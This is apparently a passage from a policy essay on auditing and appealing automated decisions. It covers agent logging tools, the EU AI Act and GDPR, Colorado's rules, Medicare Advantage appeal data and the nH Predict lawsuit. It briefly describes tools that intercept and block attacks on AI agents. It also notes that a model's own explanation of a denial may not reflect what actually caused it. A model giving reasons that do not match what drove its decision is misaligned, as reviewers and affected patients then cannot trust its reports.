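Recording each tool call before it runs adds little delay compared with the one to 30 seconds that a model typically takes to respond. Nian and colleagues report tests of Aegis, a program that intercepts each call, checks it against the rules and writes a signed, chained record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks that the researchers had prepared, and wrongly stopped six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

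*Agent Flight Recorder* takes far less time, a median of about 48 millionths of a second per event, but it only writes each call down, whereas Aegis sends the call to another program and decides whether to allow it, so the two figures aren't comparable. Most of the recorder's tests used simulated work, and Bindschaedler and colleagues confirmed the general pattern on only 38 events from real coding agents. Each entry took 512 bytes, compared with 272 in an ordinary log. At two actions a second, this is about 88 megabytes a day, or 16 gigabytes over six months, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Copies of the documents the agent read could need much more space.

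Finding old entries can be slower than writing new ones. In Jing's tests on a log of 50,000 lines, finding a recent entry took 164 milliseconds. After he changed the software to search backwards from the end, it took less than 1 millisecond, but finding the oldest entry still took 228. The claims agent would write 50,000 lines in about seven hours, so a log that people need to search months later needs an index.

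### Working without a log

Sometimes the log is missing, or nobody ever had all of it. If the claims agent's text ends up in an email or another company's complaints system, the record of which agent wrote it may not be included. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical pattern in each agent's choice of words, so an auditor who holds the keys to the patterns can work out which agent wrote which part of a document.

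In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a test that removed every agent's identity, it assigned only 21.5% to 24.5% correctly, compared with 0% to 4.2% for other methods. Random guessing would be right 17% to 25% of the time, so the second result is weak evidence unless the scoring required more than picking the right agent.

The method also works only on text. It could help establish which agent wrote the patient's denial letter, but not which agent cancelled a payment, because a cancellation leaves no prose to analyse. It also can't determine whether the agent followed a rule, and it can't repair a log that someone has altered.

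*Auditable Agents* acknowledges that its evidence as a whole comes from its authors' own tools. They have not yet carried out a complete audit of a working system that tests all five conditions, and the paper gives no guidance on how complete a log must be.

### Logging duties under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks, let the provider monitor the system after selling it, and let the deployer oversee its use. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Like the Act's other main high-risk duties, these apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

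Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system, or who should write them. An insurer might therefore comply and still be unable to establish who approved a cancellation. Technical standards may fill in some of the detail. An international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached the final draft stage in August 2026, and a European one is awaiting approval.

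Some errors also take much longer than six months to discover. Australia's Robodebt scheme began in 2015, and the government did not start large-scale refunds until 2020. A department that deleted its logs after six months would have had no record of how it calculated most of those debts. The Act sets only a minimum, so an insurer can keep its logs longer if data protection law allows. A sensible minimum for the insurer would be the time a patient has to appeal plus the time the appeal takes.

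### Keeping records and protecting privacy

A log that can be used to explain a denial probably contains a diagnosis, a bank account and the name of the employee who approved it. The longer the insurer keeps the log, the more an intruder can steal and the more easily managers can use it to watch their staff. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording facts about an event rather than its full text, removing personal details where possible, and logging each time someone reads the log.

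Deleting personal data from a hash chain would normally break it. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the sensitive content and calculating the chain from fingerprints of that content. When the retention period ends, the software erases the encrypted content, keeps the rest of the entry and adds a new entry to record the erasure. The chain still passes every check, and an auditor can still confirm, for example, that the system denied a claim at a particular time.

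However, the auditor can no longer find out why. If the insurer erases the content while the patient can still appeal, her reviewer can use the unbroken chain to confirm that a decision was made, but can't judge whether it was right. The insurer should therefore suspend erasure for any claim under appeal and any other claim that may share the same fault.

Encryption also lets the insurer limit what an auditor sees. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of 1,000 can receive only those three keys. This limit holds only while the insurer keeps the batch key private, because the software derives every event key in a batch from it. If a court orders the insurer to hand over the batch key, the recipient can read the entire batch. Deleting a single event is also difficult, because anyone with the batch key can recreate an event key that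 has been destroyed. *Agent Flight Recorder* does not claim that its method of erasure satisfies EU data protection law. Compliance may depend on whether someone could link the remaining details to a person.

### The model's own explanation

The insurer could also ask the model to explain each denial and store the explanation. This might help a reviewer know where to look, but it is not a record of what caused the decision. The model generates an explanation the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that the explanation matches the actual cause. Ojewale and colleagues cite research on such unfaithful explanations, including *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023).

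Bindschaedler and colleagues log the action that the model proposed but not its reasoning. They omit the reasoning because its form varies between providers and versions, it may contain private information or trade secrets, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to record it. A reviewer therefore loses some clues, such as a plan that the agent considered and rejected.

It is safer to test a stored explanation than to assume it is true. Suppose the model writes that it denied the claim for the knee operation because exclusion 14 applies. The insurer can rerun the claim several times with exclusion 14 removed from the policy. If the model still refuses the claim, its explanation was at best incomplete, and the cause may be something else in the file. The insurer can run this test only if it has kept the model version, the settings and the documents the agent read.

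## The right to appeal and how a review is carried out

With a good audit trail, the insurer could find the patient's mistaken denial by itself, but she can't count on anyone there to look for it unless she appeals, which obliges someone to do so. An appeal has seven steps: notice of the decision, the reasons for it, access to the data behind it, submission of the appeal, the review, a new decision and a remedy. An institution can formally offer all seven and still defeat the appeal by making one of them useless.

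The patient's problem is a misread rule. Wrong data needs a different correction, as in this second invented case. A woman in Denver applies to rent an apartment. The landlord's screening software matches her to the record of someone with the same name, whom another landlord evicted in 2023. The software applies its rules correctly to that person's history, and the landlord turns her down.

### Which decisions a person can appeal

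Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under Article 22(3), an institution that relies on a contract or consent must offer at least human intervention, a chance for the person to give their point of view, and a way to contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain its own safeguards. Because the patient's claim contains health data, her insurer can leave the decision to software alone only if she explicitly consents or a law that serves a substantial public interest allows it.

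In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21, 2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank "draws strongly" on the score. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Without this ruling, a bank could buy a score, have an employee sign the refusal, and argue that a person made the decision, so it was not "solely" automated. The agency could deny having decided anything, and the bank would be unable to explain the score. The ruling leaves a practical difficulty because the agency's staff can change the score but only the bank can grant the loan.

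The UK loosened its version with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in British law and dropped the general restriction for decisions that don't use sensitive data such as health records. Institutions may automate these decisions as long as they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so the rules still apply when a clerk signs off on the output without reviewing it.

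The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 protects people who work through apps, such as delivery riders. It also covers decisions that an automated system supports but does not make. EU countries must put it into national law by 2 December 2026.

In the United States, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers systems that only assist a person in making a decision. It applies when the system's output is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. The decision must also concern education, employment, housing, finance, insurance, healthcare, or essential government services and benefits.

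When a person also examines a case, it can be hard to tell whether an AI's output affected the outcome. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), Colorado's draft rules from October 2026 presume that a tool influenced any manager who saw its recommendation and made the same choice, even one who interviewed every candidate and read every file. The employer can try to rebut this presumption. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) reports that some speakers at a public hearing that month wanted the test to depend on whether the person had relied on the tool. That would be fairer to careful managers, but a careless one could claim to have reached the same view independently, and the rejected candidate would struggle to disprove it.

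California's rules, which also take effect on 1 January 2027, cover much less. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026), they apply only to systems that substantially replace human decision-making, and only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of about $28 million. A system is exempt if someone with authority to change the decision understands the system's output and analyses it along with other relevant information. A business can therefore avoid the duty to offer an appeal by involving such a person from the start, whereas in Colorado the rejected person may still be entitled to have the decision reviewed.

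A business covered by California's rules can either let people opt out of the automated system or offer a human appeal afterwards. If a lender has 10,000 applicants and 5% of them opt out, staff decide 500 cases from scratch. If the system instead rejects 2,000 of the applicants and 10% of those appeal, staff review only 200. The appeal is cheaper for this lender, and applicants don't have to predict that the system will misjudge them. But an appeal comes only after the loss, which an opt-out can prevent. Some people get neither option because the rules have exceptions, such as one for hiring tools that only assess a candidate's ability to do the job and don't unlawfully discriminate.

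The table applies each law to the patient, as if she and her insurer were in the place concerned.

| Law | What a covered person can request | Does it cover her denied claim? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human intervention, a chance to comment and a way to contest the decision | Yes, if the system alone denied it |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation | Probably not, if the high-risk list excludes claims systems |
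| Platform Work Directive | An explanation, a review and a correction | No, because it covers only platform workers |
| UK Act of 2025 | Much the same as under the GDPR | Yes, if no person was meaningfully involved |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Correction of data, and a human review where commercially reasonable | Almost certainly not |
| California's rules | An opt-out or a human appeal | Probably not, because insurance isn't on the list |

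Colorado's statute lists insurance claims among the decisions it covers, but it treats insurers subject to the state's separate insurance law on algorithms as already compliant. It also exempts most decisions by organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, including health insurers. Public benefits are on the list too, but Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) reports the Colorado Department of Law's view that the Act does not apply to state and local governments. On that view, people whom a state agency wrongly accuses of benefit fraud, as happened in Michigan, would have to rely on other law.

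### Notice and reasons

The Denver applicant is in a better position because housing is on Colorado's list and no such exemption applies to her landlord. Before the decision, the landlord must give her notice, which can be a prominent link or poster that mentions the automated system. If the decision is adverse, the landlord must give her a second notice within 30 days that describes the decision and the system's part in it in plain language, and explains how she can get more information and exercise her rights.

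Thirty days is a long time to wait when the harm is immediate. Someone else will probably be living in the apartment by then. If the patient's insurer had the same deadline, its notice could arrive 27 days after Friday's missed payment. The Platform Work Directive sets a stricter deadline for the most serious decisions. A platform that closes a rider's account or refuses to pay for completed work must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect.

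A prompt notice can still fail to explain the decision. The Court of Justice set a standard for explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), after a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of which procedure and principles were actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough. One way to meet the standard is to explain how far a change in the data would have changed the result.

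Suppose the Denver screening software starts at 50 points, adds two for each year of rental history, deducts 30 for an eviction and sets the pass mark at 45. The applicant has rented for five years and has one eviction on her record, so her score is 50 + 10 − 30 = 30. A real formula could have hundreds of terms, and she would learn very little from it. If the landlord writes that she would have scored 60 without the eviction, she knows which entry to dispute.

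Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* ruling, they must then give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. Colorado's statute lets a company withhold a trade secret if it notifies the person, and the company doesn't have to show the material to a neutral party.

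The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August that the department later revised, went into more detail about the reasons a company had to give for a decision. A company could not simply refer to its "internal standards or policies". It had to disclose any score it had used and the data behind that score, and identify any fact that led to automatic rejection. A company that could not explain how its system had influenced a decision would have been in breach, which would have ruled out some systems.

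But the same draft accepted "health condition information" as a specific reason. If the patient's letter contained only that phrase, she still wouldn't know that the system had applied exclusion 14. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the rules by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, argues that people need to be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with them. The patient couldn't do that if she knew only the category of data.

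Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision, but not a right to have the decision reconsidered. A rejected borrower could still use the explanation to find grounds for an appeal under Article 22 of the GDPR. The right to an explanation already applies, though its scope before December 2027 is unclear.

### Getting the data and correcting it

In Colorado, the applicant can ask for the system's name, version and developer, and for the types, categories and sources of the personal data it used. Under the August draft, a company had to provide this information immediately to anyone who followed its link or called its toll-free number, and within ten business days to anyone who wrote. It also had to name each source, including the original source behind any data broker. The applicant could then trace the data from the landlord to the screening company, and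 from there to the court record of another woman's eviction.

According to the law firm Seyfarth, people could also obtain the scores, predictions and inferences that the system had used about them. The company had to present these in a form that would help them decide whether to seek a correction or a review, and unexplained internal codes were not enough. The statute weakens this step by requiring the landlord to pass on only those details of the system that it has received from the developer. The developer has its own duty to supply them, but if it doesn't, the applicant has to wait while the two companies dispute who is at fault.

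Once the applicant has found the mistake, she can ask for its correction. The statute covers incorrect facts but not opinions, predictions or scores, so she can't require the landlord to change her score from 30 to 60. She can require that the eviction be removed, and the same formula then gives 60.

The patient needs someone to read the exclusion again. A right to correct data would not help her, because her name, policy and operation are recorded accurately and the insurer could truthfully reply that it had found nothing to correct.

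### Submitting the appeal

An institution can discourage appeals without refusing any, as happened in Robodebt when letters left out the telephone number. The August draft in Colorado addressed this by requiring companies to offer at least two ways to submit a request, one of them online if the company had a website or an app. Companies had to accept requests at any hour and have someone able to process them check regularly for new ones. The draft also prohibited retaliation, which matters to an employee who wants to challenge a refused promotion and keep working for the same manager.

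One rule in the draft could have caused needless appeals. A company that rejected someone because information was missing had to tell them what was missing, but it didn't have to accept that information until they requested a human review. A job applicant who forgot to attach a licence would have had to request a review to get the licence considered.

Appealing a decision does not necessarily stop it from taking effect. The October draft would have required companies to pause an adverse outcome, where possible, while they corrected the data. A bank that is about to close an account can do this fairly easily by leaving it open. A pause helps a rejected rental applicant only if the landlord also holds the apartment. A pause tied to data correction would not help someone in the patient's position.

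Under the GDPR, an institution has one month to tell a person what it has done about their request, and can extend this by two months for complicated cases. A reply at the end of that period may be too late for the patient, whose rent is due well before then.

### What the reviewer has to do

Colorado's statute requires a reviewer with "authority to approve, modify, or override" the decision. For the review to count as meaningful, the reviewer must also:

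- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not default to the system's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's intended use, its main limitations, the categories of data that went into it and the principal factors behind it.

For the patient's claim, the primary evidence is the policy and the surgeon's report. A sensible reviewer would read both, together with her objection, and decide whether the policy covers the operation before looking at the system's answer. The reviewer would then compare that answer with their own, see that the system had applied exclusion 14, and find out why. The statute doesn't prescribe this order, but a reviewer who starts with the system's denial is more likely to look for reasons to agree with it.

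An organization can meet each of the four conditions in name only. It may give the reviewer a one-page summary instead of the policy, a half-hour video as training, or a target of 40 reviews a day that leaves no time to disagree. The reviewer's authority to override the decision may exist only on paper.

The August draft included safeguards against some of this. According to Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, it called for reviewers who were independent of the original decision-maker where feasible, understood the subject and were free from managerial pressure. It also barred them from using automated decision-making technology in the review. This ban may still allow some AI tools, because the statute's definition of such technology excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. A reviewer might therefore rely on an AI summary of the patient's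 file, and if the summary omitted the relevant sentence of the policy, the reviewer could repeat the system's mistake.

Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't define "human intervention". Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, the reviewer should have the authority and ability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the person affected has added.

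Speakers at the Colorado hearing asked whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether it changes the outcome. Outcomes are easier to count, but the share of decisions changed doesn't measure how often reviewers catch real errors. If reviewers uphold 95% of decisions, the system may be very accurate or the reviewers may be deferring to it. A quota for changed decisions would be worse, since a reviewer could meet it by reversing correct ones.

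### "To the extent commercially reasonable"

Colorado requires a company to offer a review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the statute doesn't define. A landlord with six apartments may well have nobody with the right training who wasn't involved in the original decision, but a company with 60,000 apartments could make that argument much less convincingly.

The August draft listed factors to consider, including the size and reversibility of the harm, the company's size and capacity, and the availability of qualified reviewers. It also presumed that a review was reasonable if the harm was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as housing. Even this presumption might not have helped the Denver applicant, because the landlord could point out that she lost one apartment and could rent another.

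The Colorado Department of Law adopted its rules on 19 November 2026, and they become final 20 days after publication. The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) lists harm to the consumer, the cost of the review, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff among the factors in the adopted rules. A company that refuses a review must support its refusal with specific evidence. This requirement is probably the most useful protection in this part of the rules, because a rejected applicant cannot know what a review would cost the landlord.

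### The new decision and the remedy

Colorado's statute sets no deadline for the review and does not expressly require written reasons for the result. Under the Platform Work Directive, the platform must send a precise, reasoned reply in writing within two weeks of the request. If the original decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it without delay, within two weeks at most, or pay compensation if correction is impossible. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions in future, which can include changing the system or no longer using it.

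That last duty would matter a great deal in the insurance example, because most of the affected patients never appeal. If the insurer corrects only the decisions that patients successfully appeal, the other patients stay unpaid.

Running the system again isn't always a genuine reconsideration. A rerun may be enough for the Denver applicant once the eviction is removed from her file. For the patient, it would repeat the misreading and produce the same denial, and the insurer would then write to her that it had reconsidered her claim. Her remedy also has to be applied in the payment system.

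Colorado requires deployers to keep the records needed to show compliance for at least three years after a decision, compared with six months for automatic logs under the AI Act. The Colorado statute's examples are version identifiers, lists of changes and documents about efforts to reduce risks. None of these would show whether a reviewer had opened the patient's policy, so Thornhill, in the comment, asks for records of what reviewers considered.

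### Enforcing the right in Colorado

If the landlord ignores the Denver applicant's request, she can't sue under the Act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. The applicant keeps any rights she has under other laws, such as those against discrimination. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed, unless the company violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. The applicant might then get her review, but long after the landlord has let the apartment. For the financial year 2026–27, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the Act and assumed that the department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

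By contrast, someone with a complaint under the GDPR can go to a data protection authority or to court, and can claim compensation for damage.

A lawsuit by the AI company xAI has temporarily stopped even the attorney general from enforcing the Act. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days after the final rules are adopted to ask a federal court to block the Act, though it may decide not to. The attorney general can't enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request. The court's order, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), also bars enforcement for violations that happen before that date. On that wording, if a landlord refuses every request for a review in January 2027 and the court rules in March, the attorney general can't later pursue the January refusals.

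In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department had said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", an assurance that does not bind later enforcement decisions. It had also not published an estimate of compliance costs. These are fair complaints about rules adopted six weeks before they take effect, but the legislature set the date in May, along with the basic duties of notice, correction and review. The privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations asked the department for stronger rules.

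### The proposed change to Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting the opening of Article 22 of the GDPR. The current text states a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and then lists the exceptions. The new text would instead begin with the cases in which an institution may make such decisions. These would still be contract, legal authorisation and explicit consent, but a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments of July 2026 and needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council to become law.

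Supporters argue that this would give businesses legal certainty. A person could make almost any decision about a loan or insurance claim. So if "necessary" means that only a machine could make the decision, the contract exception hardly ever applies, and an online lender can't be sure that its instant approvals are lawful. Supporters also point out that customers would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

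Critics answer that the necessity test protects people because it depends on whether a person could decide instead. Without that condition, an institution could automate a decision because it is cheaper, and the customer would have to find any error afterwards. Critics also object to replacing a right with a list of permissions, since people who need a loan or insurance can rarely negotiate how the company decides.

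Most of the disagreement is about whether a later review can make up for having no person involved in the original decision. Supporters of relying on later review have a good case for small online loans, where a customer who receives clear reasons and a quick review may lose very little. Their case is weaker for decisions that do serious harm within days, because the GDPR allows a month or more for a reply, and weaker still for people who never appeal.

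## How well appeals correct errors

A later review can make up for errors in automated decisions only if it catches them. Some of the best figures on how often this happens come from American health insurance. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurers' alternatives to Medicare, the federal health programme for older and disabled people. Most of these plans require prior authorisation for some treatments, meaning the insurer must approve the treatment before it will pay.

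*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the research organisation KFF, analyses the insurers' own reports. Insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of those they reviewed on appeal. There were therefore about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, while the other 3.6 million denials were not appealed.

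The figures don't isolate decisions made by AI. Insurers report totals for each government contract, and these totals combine denials by doctors, clerks and software.

KFF's newer analysis, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in 2025. The figure covers six insurers and leaves out urgent requests, so it doesn't establish that initial decisions improved after 2024. Insurers also had to publish only percentages, not counts, so a plan that reports overturning 0% of appealed denials may have rejected every appeal or received none.

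### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

It is tempting to conclude from an 80% overturn rate that 80% of denials are wrong. Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 requests, patients appeal 1,000 of them, and the insurer overturns 800. If all 800 were mistakes and the other 200 appealed denials were right, the total number of wrong denials is

800 + 9,000q

where q is the share of wrong decisions among the 9,000 that nobody appealed. The appeals provide no direct information about q, and the result depends almost entirely on it.

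| Assumption about the 9,000 | Wrong denials left uncorrected | Error rate for all 10,000 | Share of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong as often as the appealed ones (80%) | 7,200 | 80% | 10% |
| Wrong half as often (40%) | 3,600 | 44% | 18% |
| 500 of them wrong (5.6%) | 500 | 13% | 62% |
| All correct | 0 | 8% | 100% |

The last column shows d, the share of errors discovered, from the earlier loss formula. An appeal system could produce the same 800 reversals whether it catches every error or misses nine in ten.

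The first row is probably too pessimistic, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. Two American reviews of insurance denials support this. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), by the Office of Inspector General at the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, examined a random sample of 250 prior authorisation denials from one week in June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed them. Coding experts read the files, and doctors examined the medical records in some cases. The report estimated that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. An earlier review by the same office found that insurers overturned about 75% of the denials appealed between 2014 and 2016. The years differ, and the earlier figure includes refusals to pay for treatment already given, but these differences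 are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Texas Medical Association's *Medicare Advantage Plans Wrongly Denied Prior Auth, Payment Requests, Fed Report Shows* puts the 13% at a projected 1,631 wrongful denials in that one week, or nearly 85,000 in a year at the same rate.

The inspector general's report also allows a rough estimate of what share of errors appeals correct. In 2018, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 1.5 million prior authorisation requests and overturned 86,193 of those denials on appeal. If 13% of the denials were wrong, the rate for 15 large insurers in 2019, then appeals corrected at most 44% of the 195,000 wrongful denials, even if every reversal corrected a real mistake. The estimate could be well off because it applies that rate to all insurers in a different year.

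Some reversals don't correct a mistake. As KFF points out, a request may have lacked a document that the insurer needed, and the doctor may have sent it with the appeal. In that case, the first decision was reasonable on the evidence available. In some of the sampled cases, though, insurers wrongly claimed that the paperwork was insufficient when the medical records already in the file supported the treatment.

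Overturn rates also depend on what happens after an appeal fails. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, which gives the insurer a reason to review the appeal carefully. Privately managed plans in Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, have no automatic outside medical review, and they overturned only 47% of appealed denials in 2025. Plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, which also lack automatic outside review, overturned 43%.

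The share of denials overturned on appeal also varies by type of care. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care* found that 19 insurers overturned 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals in June 2024. The same insurers overturned 95% that month for skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay, according to the office's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. The rules on outside review were the same for both types of care. A patient therefore can't learn much about her own chances from an average across all services.

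UnitedHealth overturned 99.7% of its nursing-facility denials that were appealed, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* in Becker's. Either its first reviews were very poor, or it gave way to almost anyone who objected. In both cases, whether a patient received care after a denial depended largely on whether someone appealed.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth developed nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with similar patients in a database of six million, using diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function, and predicts a length of stay and a discharge date. In November 2023, patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. Their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company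 used the program in place of doctors' judgement and disciplined employees who departed from its predictions.

News reports have often repeated two unsound numbers from the complaint. The first is a "90% error rate" for nH Predict. The complaint infers this rate from the plaintiffs' belief that over 90% of denials are reversed on appeal, which is the same inference that the table above rules out. The second is that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. That figure comes from a study of marketplace plans in 2021, but the lawsuit is about Medicare Advantage, where the share is many times higher.

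The inspector general's nursing-facility figures are better evidence, though they don't isolate the program's effect. In June 2024, naviHealth processed half of all requests and denied 14% of those, compared with 11% when insurers processed requests themselves. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers overturned 97% of them. But Becker's reports that naviHealth's denial rates were far higher for long-term acute care hospitals (73%) and inpatient rehabilitation (68%). The company has stated under oath that it doesn't use nH Predict for either, so something else must account for those denials, perhaps its criteria or its instructions to staff. The same causes could also contribute to nursing-facility denials.

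No court has decided whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions, and UnitedHealth calls the claim that it does a "faulty premise". The judge dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. Those two claims depend on the plan documents, which stated that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The *Order* (2026) issued by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota on 9 March required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how the program works, whether it was meant to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company's AI review board oversaw it. UnitedHealth may withhold the data, rules and source code.

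On 1 September, the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, according to the court's *Minute Entry* (2026). The plaintiffs had opposed this in the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026). The doctrine generally prevents courts from awarding damages that would amount to changing a price filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs claim, among other things, that customers overpaid for their insurance. If the defence succeeds, customers might be unable to recover the overpayment even if they prove that the company broke its promise.

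The judge also extended the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence to 14 October and told the parties to propose new dates for the other steps. The court's earlier *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) had given the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected patients, and required the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. A similar suit against Humana, which began with Barrows and Hagood's *Class Action Complaint* (2023), is also slow. Its *Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the two sides until April 2027 to exchange arguments about a class action. A judgment in 2028 could compensate an elderly patient who had to leave a nursing facility in 2022, but it would come too late to provide the therapy the patient missed.

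### Complaints about removed posts

Online platforms make far more decisions than insurers, and each usually matters less. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge, when a platform removes a post or suspends an account. Article 20 requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on these complaints and bars platforms from using software alone to make them. Article 21 lets users take the dispute to a certified out-of-court body, whose decisions aren't binding.

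The Act requires platforms to disclose more than Medicare Advantage insurers do. Platforms must tell the user whether they used automated means to reach the decision. Their public reports must include how many complaints they received, how many decisions they reversed, and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Readers can thus compare the overturn rate with a separate estimate of errors, although the platform makes that estimate itself.

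Appealed content removals are probably a more selective sample than appealed insurance decisions. A shop that loses its account will notice within hours and complain, but someone whose three-year-old holiday photo is removed may never find out. The dispute bodies see an even narrower group, since few people will pursue a deleted comment through a second procedure. Their overturn rates can also be high for reasons unrelated to the content, for example if a body rules for the user whenever the platform fails to send it the disputed post.

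### What people want from a review

Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022), in *What's the Appeal?*, studied which ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision people consider fair. Participants chose between reviews that differed in who carried them out, how they were done and how long they took. They preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. Some of their reasons were about dignity and being understood, but they also favoured the process that seemed most likely to give them a better outcome.

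*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) reports a different result on human involvement. The researchers showed 267 people a loan decision and varied whether it came with an explanation, human oversight and a way to contest it. Participants rated the information they received as fairer when they got an explanation, and the procedure as fairer when they could contest the decision. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight had an effect. The two studies may be compatible, since people can want a person to hear their own appeal without being reassured that an employee oversees the system.

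Neither experiment tested whether the preferred reviews were more accurate. If a friendly reviewer listens for half an hour and then confirms a wrong denial, a patient who doesn't know it was wrong might still rate the review as fair.

### Whether reviewers notice the machine's mistakes

People who see a computer's answer first often follow it, a tendency known as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers made some suggestions wrong on purpose. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

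De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied an American child-welfare hotline during a period when a fault caused its software to display some incorrect risk scores. Call workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the family and could notice that the score didn't fit what they knew.

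An appeal reviewer is more like the call workers than the radiologists, because the patient has already objected and may have added a surgeon's letter. The reviewer loses that advantage if they have time to read only the system's summary. In the case of the 10,000 denials, deferential reviewers may have wrongly upheld some of the 200.

An insurer can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by mixing files with known mistakes into their ordinary work. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors, the detection rate is 60%. The result depends on which errors are planted, so they should include subtle ones, such as a misread exclusion, as well as obvious ones, such as a missing signature. The insurer also has to withdraw the test files before anyone acts on them.

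### Green's case against relying on human oversight

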